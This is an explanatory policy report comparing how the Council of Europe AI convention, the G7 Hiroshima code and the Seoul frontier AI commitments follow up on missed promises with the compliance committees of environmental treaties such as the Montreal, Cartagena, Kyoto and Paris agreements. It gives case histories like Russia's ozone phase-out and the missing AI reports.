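# Facilitative follow-up in existing AI governance instruments, compared with environmental compliance committees

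## What is facilitative follow-up?

Facilitative follow-up means checking how someone is carrying out a promise in order to help and prompt them rather than punish them. Environmental treaties have worked this way since the early 1990s, mostly through standing committees that take up the cases of countries that fall behind. Three international instruments on artificial intelligence now also have some form of follow-up: a Council of Europe treaty, a code of conduct that the G7 governments drew up for AI developers, and a set of commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. None of them carries penalties, but they differ a good deal in what happens when someone fails to keep a promise, and missing reports illustrate this difference well.

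### A report that does not arrive

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on the safe handling and cross-border movement of genetically modified organisms. Every few years, each Party (a state or organisation that the treaty binds) must submit a national report on how it is applying the treaty. By 2024, Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea had failed to submit two reports in a row. The treaty's secretariat (its permanent staff) and its Compliance Committee had each contacted them many times and offered help with writing the reports. In October 2024, the meeting of all the Parties went further and cautioned the three countries (Convention on Biological Diversity, *CP-11/1. Compliance*, 2024). It also asked for the overdue reports urgently and encouraged the three governments to seek the committee's assistance.

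Belize and Libya have since filed their reports. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), both used money from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental work in developing countries. Both the caution and the money came before the reports, so we can't tell from this case which of them prompted the filings. Papua New Guinea received the same caution, and the fund extended support to it too, but it still hadn't filed by June 2026. It had told the secretariat that it planned to file that year but faced difficulties. The committee asked its chair to write again to the country's foreign minister. It also agreed that if no report came before the next meeting of the Parties, it would recommend that the Parties express "grave concern" and ask the committee to work out "possible measures"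 for the meeting after that.

The secretariat notices when a Party doesn't report, because counting reports is part of its job. For the latest round, due on 28 February 2026, it had counted 119 reports by the deadline and 135, or 78 per cent of Parties, by the June meeting. Starting three months after a deadline, it asks the remaining Parties why they haven't reported. For this round, the committee told its chair to write to any Party with a report still missing on 30 November. If a Party stays silent long enough, the committee takes it up as an individual case, which may go before all the other Parties.

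Something similar happened with AI a few months after that caution. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on which companies could report how they apply the G7's code of conduct. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, had already pledged to complete it (OECD, 2025), and the first reports were due by 15 April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which published the first batch, listed nineteen organisations, including every early pledger except Amazon.

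The published framework doesn't make anyone responsible for asking about a missing report, set a date for asking, or provide a meeting where the matter could be raised. A reader can notice the gap only by comparing the February announcement with the list of reports. Amazon may have filed later, since the first round eventually came to 25 reports, and someone at the OECD may well have sent an email.

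### Help, review, and what they are not

The case for helping first is that countries often fall short of a treaty because they lack the capacity to carry it out, rather than because they have decided to defy it. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024), a chapter on how these treaty procedures have developed, makes this observation. A fine will not get a report out of a biosafety office with two staff and no budget, but money and a template might.

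"Facilitative" describes the response to a missed commitment, whether or not that commitment is binding. Parties to the Cartagena Protocol, for example, are legally required to file reports, and a party that fails to file is in breach even though the response is a letter and an offer of help. People often take a soft response as a sign that the commitment was optional. Some commitments in the AI instruments are optional and others are not, so it helps to ask separately whether a commitment is binding and how a failure to meet it is handled.

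Under pledge and review, each participant sets its own promise, and others then examine what it promised and did. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, under which every country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. Reviews vary in thoroughness. Individual review, at the thorough end, examines one party's or company's performance and reaches a conclusion about it. The Paris Agreement has a version of this for the reports that countries file every two years. *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, from the UNFCCC (the UN's climate convention, whose secretariat also serves the Paris Agreement), explains that each report goes through a technical expert review, accompanied by a session with other countries on that Party's progress. A survey of common practice across many filers can be very informative, but it is not individual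 review, because it reaches no conclusion about any one of them.

A compliance committee is a standing treaty body that considers individual parties' shortfalls in compliance and recommends or decides a response. It follows a non-compliance procedure, the written rules for receiving, considering and closing a case. In most environmental treaties, the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all parties that oversees the treaty, has the final say. The Paris Agreement's committee is an exception and adopts its own decisions. Some committees are not purely facilitative, because their procedures can punish a country by suspending its rights under the treaty, according to the 2024 chapter.

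In court, two sides argue and a third party applies the law and issues a binding ruling. A compliance committee instead acts for all the Parties at once, which suits problems like ozone depletion, where a breach harms everybody a little and nobody in particular has a reason to sue. Committees' conclusions are not formally binding, except possibly those of the enforcement branch under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that came before the Paris Agreement.

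Sanctions deliberately penalize a country, for example by restricting its trade or taking away its vote. The line between sanctions and facilitative follow-up is less clear than treaty language suggests, because governments dislike public embarrassment and a formal caution is embarrassing. The UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that when the Paris committee met in July 2026, its members could not agree even on whether to name twelve countries that had never answered its notifications.

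Inspection means sending someone to check in person, as nuclear inspectors do at a reactor. Facilitative follow-up relies mostly on what the party that made the promise reports about itself, so a committee can easily tell when a report is missing but has much more trouble telling when one is wrong.

### The three AI instruments

The AI convention, formally a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The states that join, and the European Union if it does, undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty legally binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

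The Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct from 2023 that sets out eleven actions for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was applying it, and the result was the questionnaire that Amazon had pledged to answer. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now also invites firms that only deploy AI to report, though reporting is voluntary for everyone. The first list of nineteen participants included a preparatory school as well as companies such as OpenAI and Google.

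Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also known as the Seoul commitments, in May 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks from its most capable models it will not accept and what it will do about them. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* also lists a stronger promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds it has set. The commitments are voluntary and create no legal duty.

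The AI convention therefore addresses states, while the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments address companies and other organisations. Companies have no seat under the convention and do not have to report under it. Their governments must address the risks that private firms create, and can do so either by applying the convention's principles to those firms or by taking "other appropriate measures".

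This matters for the comparison because environmental committees deal with governments. The argument from lack of capacity applies well to a small state that has ratified the AI convention, but poorly to Google or Microsoft, which have the resources to fill in a questionnaire. When a large developer does not report, it more likely sees no benefit or would rather not disclose something, and an offer of help addresses neither reason. The argument applies better to smaller firms, and the OECD (2026) took a facilitative step by releasing a streamlined version of its questionnaire for small and medium-sized enterprises. By then, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the framework.

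### Six questions for comparing the systems

The systems use different terms for similar things and sometimes the same term for different things. For example, "monitoring" in a G7 document can have little in common with "monitoring" in a treaty. This report therefore compares the systems by asking six questions about what each one does, whatever terms it uses.

1. Who sets the content of the promise? The Cartagena Protocol fixes it, and every Party owes the same kind of report. Under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own plan. The Seoul companies likewise choose their own risk thresholds, so a company with a lax threshold can keep its promise to the letter.

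2. What must the promiser report? The AI convention requires a first report within two years of joining but leaves the format for the Parties to settle later. The Seoul text, which ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, asks for public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or would give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company itself is in the best position to invoke that exception, and outsiders are in a poor position to question it.

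3. What starts a case? This is the trigger: a missed deadline, a referral by the secretariat, a complaint from another party or the public, or a request from the party itself. It matters a lot whether the trigger needs anyone's permission. The Paris committee has to open a case when a country has filed no climate plan. It may look into "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's report only if that country consents.

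4. Who reviews? The twelve members of the Paris committee are experts who sit in a personal capacity. The AI convention's Conference of the Parties consists of representatives of the same governments that owe the reports. For a voluntary code the answer may be journalists and researchers, or nobody.

5. What may the reviewer say or do? Under the UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*, the Paris committee can hold a dialogue with a country, help it approach funding bodies, recommend an action plan and issue findings of fact. When it takes up a missing plan or report, it may not go into what such documents contain. It can establish that a climate plan is absent, and it has no authority to call one feeble.

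6. What follows if nothing changes? For Papua New Guinea the sequence so far runs from reminders to a caution to a proposal to think about measures. In other systems the sequence ends at the reminder, or never starts.

The systems probably differ most on the third and sixth questions. A reviewer with wide powers achieves little if no event requires it to begin, and a reviewer that begins promptly can still run out of measures to take.

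### Two ways to be non-punitive

Both the Paris Agreement's committee and the Seoul commitments operate without penalties. The Paris committee does so because the governments that created it told it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and barred it from imposing penalties or sanctions or acting as an enforcement mechanism. It still opened 208 cases over missing plans and reports in 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

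The Seoul commitments carry no penalties because no body has the power to impose any. The companies agreed to develop their own internal accountability and to share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. A government may act on the information it receives, but the commitments set up no committee or secretariat and contain no procedure for dealing with a company that fails to meet them.

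The Hiroshima code is closer to Seoul than to Paris on this point, even though it involves the OECD. The OECD receives the reports, publishes them and analyses them as a group, but it has no mandate to take up one company's shortfall. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a company's appearance on the OECD's list is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The AI convention is harder to place. It creates a body, the Conference of the Parties, whose tasks include "facilitating" implementation and making specific recommendations. However, it creates no compliance committee, and its text leaves open whether the Conference will ever examine one state at a time.

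The practical difference shows when somebody does not answer. The Cartagena committee had repeatedly asked six countries, including the Bahamas and Kuwait, for plans to put their missing biosafety laws in place, and none replied. In June 2026 it concluded that it had "exhausted its means of written communication" and decided to invite them to an online meeting. The invitation is not enforcement, but the six names are in a public document, the next contact has a date, and the committee has agreed to consider further steps if the invitation also goes unanswered. If a company stayed silent under the Seoul commitments, none of this would happen unless an outsider looked into it.

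The two conditions also require different remedies. Governments that want a restrained committee to do more can amend its mandate, and the decision that adopted the Paris rules already provides for reviewing them based on experience. Where no committee exists, the participants would first have to agree on who has the right to ask a company why it has not submitted its report.

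## How does an environmental compliance committee handle a case?

The countries that joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, agreed early on who may ask a government why it has not met its obligations. Their non-compliance procedure was the first in an environmental treaty, and later treaties borrowed heavily from it. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* counts it among the "classical" procedures, together with those of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and the Aarhus Convention on the public's environmental rights. The procedure is short and has been used for decades, including in a case involving a country big enough to undo much of the treaty's work.

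### The written procedure

The Montreal Protocol contains almost nothing about what happens to a country that breaks it. Article 8 requires the Parties to approve "procedures and institutional mechanisms for determining non-compliance" and for dealing with the countries concerned. Legal experts drafted a procedure, which the Parties used provisionally and then adopted permanently in 1992 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/5*). The 1998 revision has sixteen paragraphs (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1998).

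The Implementation Committee, which hears cases, consists of ten Parties. The Meeting of the Parties, the Montreal Protocol's equivalent of a Conference of the Parties, elects them for two-year terms, aiming for geographical balance. A country can serve two consecutive terms and must then wait a year before serving again. The committee normally meets twice a year.

Its seats belong to governments, unlike those of the Paris Agreement's committee, and governments sometimes dispute who should fill them. In November 2025, a dispute over the Eastern European nominee kept delegates meeting late into the last night, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They didn't fill the committee that week. The Ozone Secretariat (2026) records that the Parties held an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok on 14 July 2026, more than halfway through the year, to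 decide on that year's outstanding membership. Their decision is in the *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

A case can start in three ways. In the first, one Party complains about another in writing and provides supporting information. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the other Party, which has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. If no reply comes, the secretariat sends a reminder. It sends the file to the committee no later than six months after receiving the complaint, with or without a reply.

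The secretariat can also start a case if it notices a possible breach while preparing its report on the data Parties submit. It first asks the government concerned for an explanation. If the government doesn't reply within three months, or if quiet diplomacy fails to resolve the matter, the secretariat informs the committee and includes the matter in its report to all the Parties.

The last way to start a case is for a government to report itself. It writes that it has made its "best, bona fide efforts" and still cannot comply, and explains why. A government has reason to do this because it can ask for help at the same time and will usually get a friendlier hearing than if others had caught it. Members of the public cannot start a case, but anyone who asks can have the committee's report.

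The secretariat's power to start a case works well here because most of the commitments are numerical limits. Each Party reports every year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. Comparing these figures with the treaty's limits shows which Parties have exceeded them, so no government has to accuse another.

The committee has limited means of checking those numbers. It can ask for more information through the secretariat, but it can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. In 1995 it considered the case of Lebanon, whose population figures, used for per-head limits, differed from those available elsewhere. The committee's president told the Parties that the secretariat should use the best available data, but that if a government insisted on its own figures after consultation, those figures should stand as a matter of principle. The Ozone Secretariat's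 *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* explains that this was because the committee was dealing with sovereign states.

The committee tries to establish the facts and possible causes "as best it can" and looks for an "amicable solution". A government facing a complaint may join the discussion, but it cannot help write or adopt the recommendation about itself, even if it holds a seat on the committee. The report containing the recommendation must reach all the Parties at least six weeks before their annual meeting. The Meeting of the Parties, rather than the committee, then decides what to do, so the whole membership takes responsibility for the outcome although a small group does the detailed work.

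The Meeting can choose from a list, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, which has three items:

- A: appropriate assistance, including money, training, technology and help with collecting data;
- B: cautions;
- C: suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including those on production, consumption, trade and access to funding.

The list is "indicative", meaning it gives examples without restricting the Parties. It does not specify whether they must work through it in order, an omission Russia later emphasized. The procedure also leaves the ordinary process for legal disputes available, so a state could in principle pursue both at once.

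### Money and markets around the committee

Assistance depends on funding. In 1990 the Parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries pay into and developing countries draw from. Its first two budgets were $240 million for 1991–1993 and $455 million for 1994–1996, according to Down To Earth's *A bracketed meeting in Geneva*. The World Bank and three UN agencies carry out the projects. In 1995 the Fund's Executive Committee approved $211 million for 511 projects and activities.

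The Fund still operates, and the Parties still argue about its size. Before their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's technical panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the Parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half the lower estimate.

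Only countries that "operate under Article 5" can draw on the Fund. These are developing countries that consume little of the chemicals, and they also get later deadlines. If a country doesn't report, the Parties can withhold both the money and the extra time by taking away this status. In 1995, after the secretariat had repeatedly tried to get data from Mauritania, the committee recommended reclassifying the country as one that does not operate under Article 5 until it reported. The committee also recommended adding Kuwait, which had sent in its data, to the list of Article 5 countries.

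Donors felt less of this pressure. At the same meeting, one delegate argued that a government that deliberately withholds its contribution should face the non-compliance procedure, just as one that withholds data does. By April 1996, Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million. The lawyer Jacob Werksman records in *Compliance and Transition* (1996) that the Parties had taken no formal decision about that debt.

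Article 4 also supports the treaty by barring Parties from trading the controlled chemicals, and certain products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that doesn't join, or that withdraws, therefore loses suppliers and customers for these goods in most of the world. In 1993 the Parties judged it unworkable for the time being to extend the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, though they left that option open.

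Article 4 also gives item C on the list some force. Werksman explains that if the Parties suspend a member's trading rights, they in effect treat it as an outsider, but only for trade. The rest of the treaty still applies to it, including the duty to phase out the chemicals.

### Russia, 1995 to 2002

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's chemical plants along with its treaty obligations. In 1992 it made about 74,500 tonnes of the main ozone-depleting substances, roughly a tenth of world production, and supplied most of its neighbours, according to the World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004). The treaty weights each tonne by how much ozone the chemical can destroy. Because Russia counted as an industrialised country, it had to stop producing and consuming CFCs, the gases then common in fridges and spray cans, by 1 January 1996, and it could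 not get money from the Multilateral Fund.

**Opening the case**

Russia first warned the other Parties in October 1994 that it was having trouble complying. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement that they might not meet their obligations. Russia wanted up to five more years to comply, financial help, and no new limits on its exports. It had not presented the statement as a report against itself, but the committee decided to treat it as one, which Werksman calls a bold step. Russia went along with the decision and sent representatives to the committee's meetings.

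Russia's government argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original treaty. It also argued that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from meeting its obligations, and that newer treaties, such as the UN's climate convention, already gave more leeway to countries moving to a market economy. Werksman points out that Russia had ratified the treaty's 1990 London Amendment, which weakens the first argument, and finds legal opinion too divided to settle the second. Neither Russia nor the committee pursued these points in any detail, and Werksman concludes that Russia raised them mainly to win sympathy.

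Russia had met its limits through 1995 largely because its industry had collapsed. Its factories had not switched to other chemicals. The treaty's technical panel noted that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving companies out of business, eliminating thousands of jobs across the region. The chair of the panel's working group expected a delay of up to four years if no aid came.

The committee refused to grant a grace period because nothing in the treaty allowed it to move one country's deadline. Instead, it tried to agree on a package with each country in difficulty, consisting of a clear statement of the problem, a political commitment, a list of steps, and an agreement on who would help. Bulgaria produced none of the chemicals, and its case went through quickly. Belarus and Ukraine accepted a package that included limits on trade. Russia agreed to most of its package, but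 its delegates would not accept two paragraphs on monitoring and exports. The committee still sent its draft recommendation to the Meeting of the Parties in Vienna.

On 7 December 1995, the last day in Vienna, the Philippines proposed tightening the draft decision on behalf of the developing countries. They wanted to stop Russian chemicals from reaching other markets through Belarus and Ukraine. Werksman notes that some of them also competed with Russia for those markets.

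The Russian delegate objected that the Parties were about to impose sanctions on a country that had so far kept all its promises. He argued that the list of measures started with assistance, followed by cautions, and that the Parties were skipping both to go straight to item C, and he asked for a vote. When Brazil asked how this would work, the secretariat explained that, by established practice, a decision opposed by a single Party was still adopted "by consensus" and the report recorded the objection. The Parties then adopted the text, and Russia replied that the decision could lead to further non-compliance.

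Werksman thinks this way of deciding, "consensus minus one", matters more in the long term than the content of the decision. The Parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation about the Fund's legal status. Without this practice, any country could veto a decision about its own breach.

The content of *Decision VII/18* was less clear. The Parties noted that Russia was still in compliance for 1995 and expected it to fall out of compliance in 1996. They "allowed" it to export to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, provided that those members did not resell anything to other Parties. The text does not explicitly ban exports elsewhere. Werksman doubts whether it imposed any ban at all, since it only implies one by permitting exports to those members.

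The paragraph on money was much clearer. Russia was to report every year on its phase-out and trade. If questions arose about its reports or actions, payment of international aid "should be contingent on" settling them with the committee.

Russia's aid came from the Global Environment Facility, which had opened a programme for former Eastern bloc countries that could not use the Multilateral Fund. The facility's rules gave the committee leverage that the treaty did not, because a country under the non-compliance procedure needed the endorsement of both the committee and the Ozone Secretariat to get ozone funding. The facility also split Russia's grant into three tranches. Before approving the second, its council asked the committee for an opinion, then made the money conditional on the secretariat confirming that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily.

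Russia's behaviour over the next two years fits this arrangement. In 1996 the Parties recorded in *Decision VIII/25* that Russia was now in breach, praised its "considerable progress", and kept the condition on the money. They also asked for detailed trade figures by February 1997, and Russia supplied them, including the suppliers, recipient countries and terms of delivery. In 1997 the Parties noted in *Decision IX/31* that Russia had introduced export controls in July 1996, with exceptions for developing countries and the Commonwealth of Independent States. They considered the exception for developing countries consistent with their Vienna decision, so that decision's vague wording had worked in Russia's favour on that point.

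By 1998 the Parties had enough data to set firmer terms. In *Decision X/26* they noted that Russia had cut its CFC consumption from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. This was progress, but consumption was still far above the zero that the treaty required. They also listed Russia's commitments, which were to consume no more than 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to stop producing CFCs and halons (gases for putting out fires) by 1 June 2000. As long as Russia kept to these commitments, the Parties would treat it as a member in good standing and support continued aid. If it did not, they would consider measures under item C, including steps to cut off the supply of the chemicals. The decision was a formal caution under item B, the step that Russia had accused the Parties of skipping three years earlier.

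Even with help to convert, fridge makers and aerosol factories had little reason to switch as long as Russian plants sold cheap CFCs. The World Bank therefore put together a separate scheme to pay the CFC producers to shut down. According to the Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), the funding was $19 million from donor governments plus $8.5 million from the Global Environment Facility. Of the compensation, 30 per cent was due once every producer had signed up, and 70 per cent only after independent experts had verified that the plants had closed for good.

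Russia missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. Production rose from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's 2004 report. The producers may have been selling as much as they could before they had to stop. The donors were also slow. The grant agreement for the closures, by then worth $26.2 million, dates from 25 October 2000, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Production was supposed to have ended almost five months earlier.

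The plants stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000. Seven companies received $17.3 million after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank committed to monitoring the sites for five more years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

In 2001 the Parties recorded the missed targets in *Decision XIII/17* and thanked Russia for closing the plants, but took none of the measures they had threatened. A year later, in *Decision XIV/35*, they noted that Russia's figures for 2001 confirmed it had completely phased out the substances concerned, and commended its efforts. According to the World Bank, however, one maker of medical sprays had taken the grant for new equipment and was still using the old propellant when the project ended in June 2004.

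The procedure achieved less than the final figures suggest. The World Bank put Russia's peak consumption at 70,000 tonnes in 1990, so most of the fall came before the Vienna decision, during an economic collapse. By May 1999 the first two tranches of the grant had eliminated only about 2,500 tonnes of annual use. The case for the procedure is stronger on production. Russia's plants could make about 140,000 tonnes a year, and an economic recovery might well have brought much of that capacity back into use. The payments removed it permanently. The committee did not raise the money, but it had spent five years establishing what Russia was obliged to do, getting the trade figures and telling donors when it was reasonable to pay.

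The trade limits are harder to assess. Werksman thought in 1996 that the promise of specific grants would probably outweigh the economic effect of such loosely worded restrictions, and the later record supports this. Russia came before the Parties again because in 2009 it had exported 70.2 tonnes of a replacement chemical to a country not party to the relevant amendments, in breach of Article 4. The Parties found in *Decision XXIII/27* that no further action was necessary, because Russia had already taken measures to prevent a repeat.

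### Aarhus: the public can start a case

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its member countries, most of them European, rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and a hearing in court. When a government violates these rights, it usually harms its own residents, so neighboring governments have little reason to get involved.

Article 15 of the Aarhus Convention allows the compliance committee to consider complaints from members of the public, but requires the procedure to be "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative". The Parties set up the committee in 2002 through Decision I/7. It now has nine members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives, and environmental organisations can nominate candidates.

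Anyone can submit a complaint. The committee rejects those that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and considers whether the person could have gone to a domestic court first. The government has up to five months to respond. The committee usually hears both sides and lets them comment on its draft findings before adopting them. As in the Montreal process, the Meeting of the Parties must then endorse the findings, and it can go as far as issuing a caution or suspending rights.

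Governments can still delay a case at that stage. In 2008 the environmental law charity ClientEarth brought a complaint itself, without needing a government to do so. It said the European Union made it nearly impossible for individuals and organisations to challenge EU decisions in EU courts. In 2017 the committee found the EU in breach. The EU would not agree to endorse the finding at that year's Meeting of the Parties, and the Parties postponed the decision until 2021. By then the complaint had led the EU to amend its rules to widen access to review, and the Meeting endorsed the finding.

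A complaint from the public also led to the convention's harshest response. The committee found that Belarus had harassed people who campaigned against a nuclear power station. Belarus later dissolved one of the organisations that had complained, and in October 2021 the Parties decided to suspend its special rights and privileges under the convention unless it reinstated the organisation. Belarus left the convention the following year.

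### Kyoto: an enforcement branch with fixed consequences

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 and allowed these countries to trade emission allowances with each other. A country with bad accounts could sell allowances it didn't have, so buyers needed some protection. This was less of a problem under the ozone treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee has two branches of ten members each, who serve as individuals. The facilitative branch gives advice and help. The enforcement branch rules on whether countries meet their emission limits, follow the accounting and reporting rules, and qualify to trade. Most of the enforcement branch's cases come from the expert teams that review each country's reports. When a team flags a problem that the country has not fixed, the question goes to the committee without any government having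 to complain. The enforcement branch can rule without the approval of the full conference of member countries. A country can appeal to the conference only against a ruling on its emission limit, and only by arguing that it was denied a fair procedure.

The rules fix the consequences in advance. A country with inadequate accounts must submit a plan to correct them, and one that no longer meets the conditions for trading loses the right to trade until it meets them again. If a country emits more than its limit, the branch deducts 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for each excess tonne, bars it from selling allowances and requires a plan for returning to compliance.

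The suspensions worked rather well. In April 2008 the branch found that Greece's system for estimating its emissions did not meet the requirements, and Greece lost its right to trade. Its government reorganised the system, and the branch restored the right that November. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later went through much the same sequence. Canada also came before the branch in 2008, for setting up its registry of allowances late, but it had fixed the problem by the hearing and the branch closed the case.

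Canada's real problem was its emissions. It had promised to bring them 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they were well above the 1990 level. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol, and put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for buying allowances abroad. The protocol lets any Party withdraw with one year's notice. Canada gave formal notice on 15 December 2011, so its withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the end of the period its promise covered.

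The enforcement branch could do nothing about this because it could rule on a country's total only after experts had reviewed the final figures and countries had been given more time to buy any allowances they lacked. That process ran until late 2015, almost three years after Canada had left.

Canada might not have been much worse off if it had stayed in the protocol. The 1.3-for-1 deduction applies to a country's next allowance, so it has no effect on a country that refuses a new limit. Japan and Russia both stayed in without accepting a limit for the period after 2012. The penalties' legal force was also uncertain, because Article 18 of the protocol requires a formal amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, and the Parties had adopted the compliance procedure in 2005 by an ordinary decision.

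The Kyoto Protocol also had no equivalent of Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, so Canada could leave without losing any customers for its oil. Russia stayed in the Montreal Protocol in 1995, when leaving would have meant losing its legal market for CFCs in the developing world and probably the grants as well.

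## What does the Paris Agreement's committee do when a country files nothing?

Under the Paris Agreement, countries write their own climate plans, file them in a public registry, and must file a new one every five years. The agreement has neither the Kyoto Protocol's negotiated emission limits nor an enforcement branch. If a country files no plan, a committee follows up. The committee took on its first large caseload in 2025, the year the Kyoto Protocol's compliance bodies concluded their work, according to UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

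The Paris Agreement's committee is the environmental committee most similar to the AI instruments. Governments set their own targets under the agreement, as companies do under the Seoul commitments, and neither group has agreed on how strict the targets should be. But the Paris Agreement has a deadline, and its committee is responsible for writing to governments that miss it.

### Membership and mandate

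Article 15 of the Agreement creates the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC). Its detailed rules are in decision 20/CMA.1, which the Parties adopted in 2018. It has 12 members and 12 alternates (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2025). Each of the UN's five regional groups has two seats, and the small island states and the least developed countries have one each. One of the two co-chairs in 2025 was Jacob Werksman, the lawyer who had analysed Russia's ozone case three decades earlier. The members try to decide by consensus. As a last resort they can vote, but a decision then needs three quarters of those present and voting, so four of the twelve can block it.

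A government can bring its own difficulties to the committee. Otherwise, the committee must open a case when a Party has failed to do one of four things:

- file a climate plan and keep one in force;
- file its mandatory reports, which cover its emissions, its progress towards its target and, for developed countries, the support they have given to others;
- take part in a session where other governments ask about its progress;
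- file a statement every two years on the climate finance it expects to provide, if it is a developed country.

Neither other governments nor members of the public can start a case by complaining to the committee. The Montreal Protocol allows complaints from governments, and the Aarhus Convention allows them from the public. The committee needs a country's consent only for cases about "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in that country's reports. It can also study problems that many countries share and raise them with the annual meeting of the Parties.

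Once it has a case, the committee has to take "appropriate measures", and the rules list five:

- talk with the country to identify what is holding it up, make recommendations and share information, including on how to get money, technology and training;
- help the country deal with the international bodies that provide these;
- recommend solutions to the country and, if it agrees, pass the recommendations on to those bodies;
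- recommend that the country draw up an action plan, and help write it if asked;
- issue findings of fact, but only about the four duties above.

### Deciding what counts as a plan

The committee cannot assess the content of a plan in these cases, but it still has to decide whether a plan exists, which has required more interpretation than one might expect. PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) describes several of the committee's discussions on this question.

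The Agreement requires each country to "maintain" a plan. In April 2025 the members agreed that this means having a plan in the registry with a time frame that covers the present. By that test, all 195 Parties were in compliance that summer. In March 2026 the committee found one country without a current plan and opened a case, which it closed in July after the country filed a new plan.

Countries must also file "successive" plans, and the committee's members disagreed about what that requires. Some thought a new plan must in principle run to a later date than the old one. Others thought it could go beyond the old plan in some other way, or that it was enough to file every five years and take account of the global stocktake, the Agreement's periodic review of collective progress. The committee noted that a new plan has to draw on the first stocktake, so it can't be older than December 2023.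 Some governments submitted documents without saying whether they were climate plans. The committee recommended that the secretariat ask them, which leaves it to each government to say what it has filed.

China's target illustrates a limit on the committee's powers. In 2025 China announced that it would cut emissions by 7–10 per cent from their level in the peak year, but did not disclose which year that is, according to *NDCs*, an analysis by the climate think tank E3G, which considers the target modest. Once a target like that is in the registry as part of a new plan, the committee has no power to ask which year China means.

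The committee's members could not agree on which countries must report on future climate finance. Some would go by whether a country calls itself developed in its own report, others by a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. Without a settled list of who must report, the committee can't open cases on this duty automatically. All 208 cases it opened in 2025 concerned plans or the other mandatory reports.

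The committee has also made slow progress on inconsistent reports. Before the March 2026 meeting, the secretariat distributed 24 expert reviews of countries' reports at random among the members and alternates, who tried to work out what counts as a significant and persistent inconsistency. By July they had 43 reviews but had still not agreed on criteria.

### The 2025–2026 round

Most countries' first reports under the Agreement's new reporting system were due by 31 December 2024, and every country's new climate plan was due by 10 February 2025. The research institute IIED counted 13 plans filed on time (*Only 13 countries submitted 2035 climate targets on time*, 2025), while the committee's figures imply 18. By either count, more than nine in ten countries missed the February deadline.

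When the committee met in April 2025, it opened no cases against six countries that had filed their plans late but before the meeting ended. It opened cases against the 171 that still had no new plan. It opened another 37 cases over missing reports, and some countries were in both groups. The least developed countries and small island states may submit these reports at their discretion, so the committee opened no cases against them over missing reports. It notified every government concerned and gave them until 22 September to explain, and they could ask for more time.

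By July, 23 governments had replied about their plans and six about their reports. The committee reminded them in its answers that it had no power to move the deadlines. By the start of October, it had received replies on behalf of another 63 Parties about plans and seven more about reports. Over 45 Parties had sent nothing.

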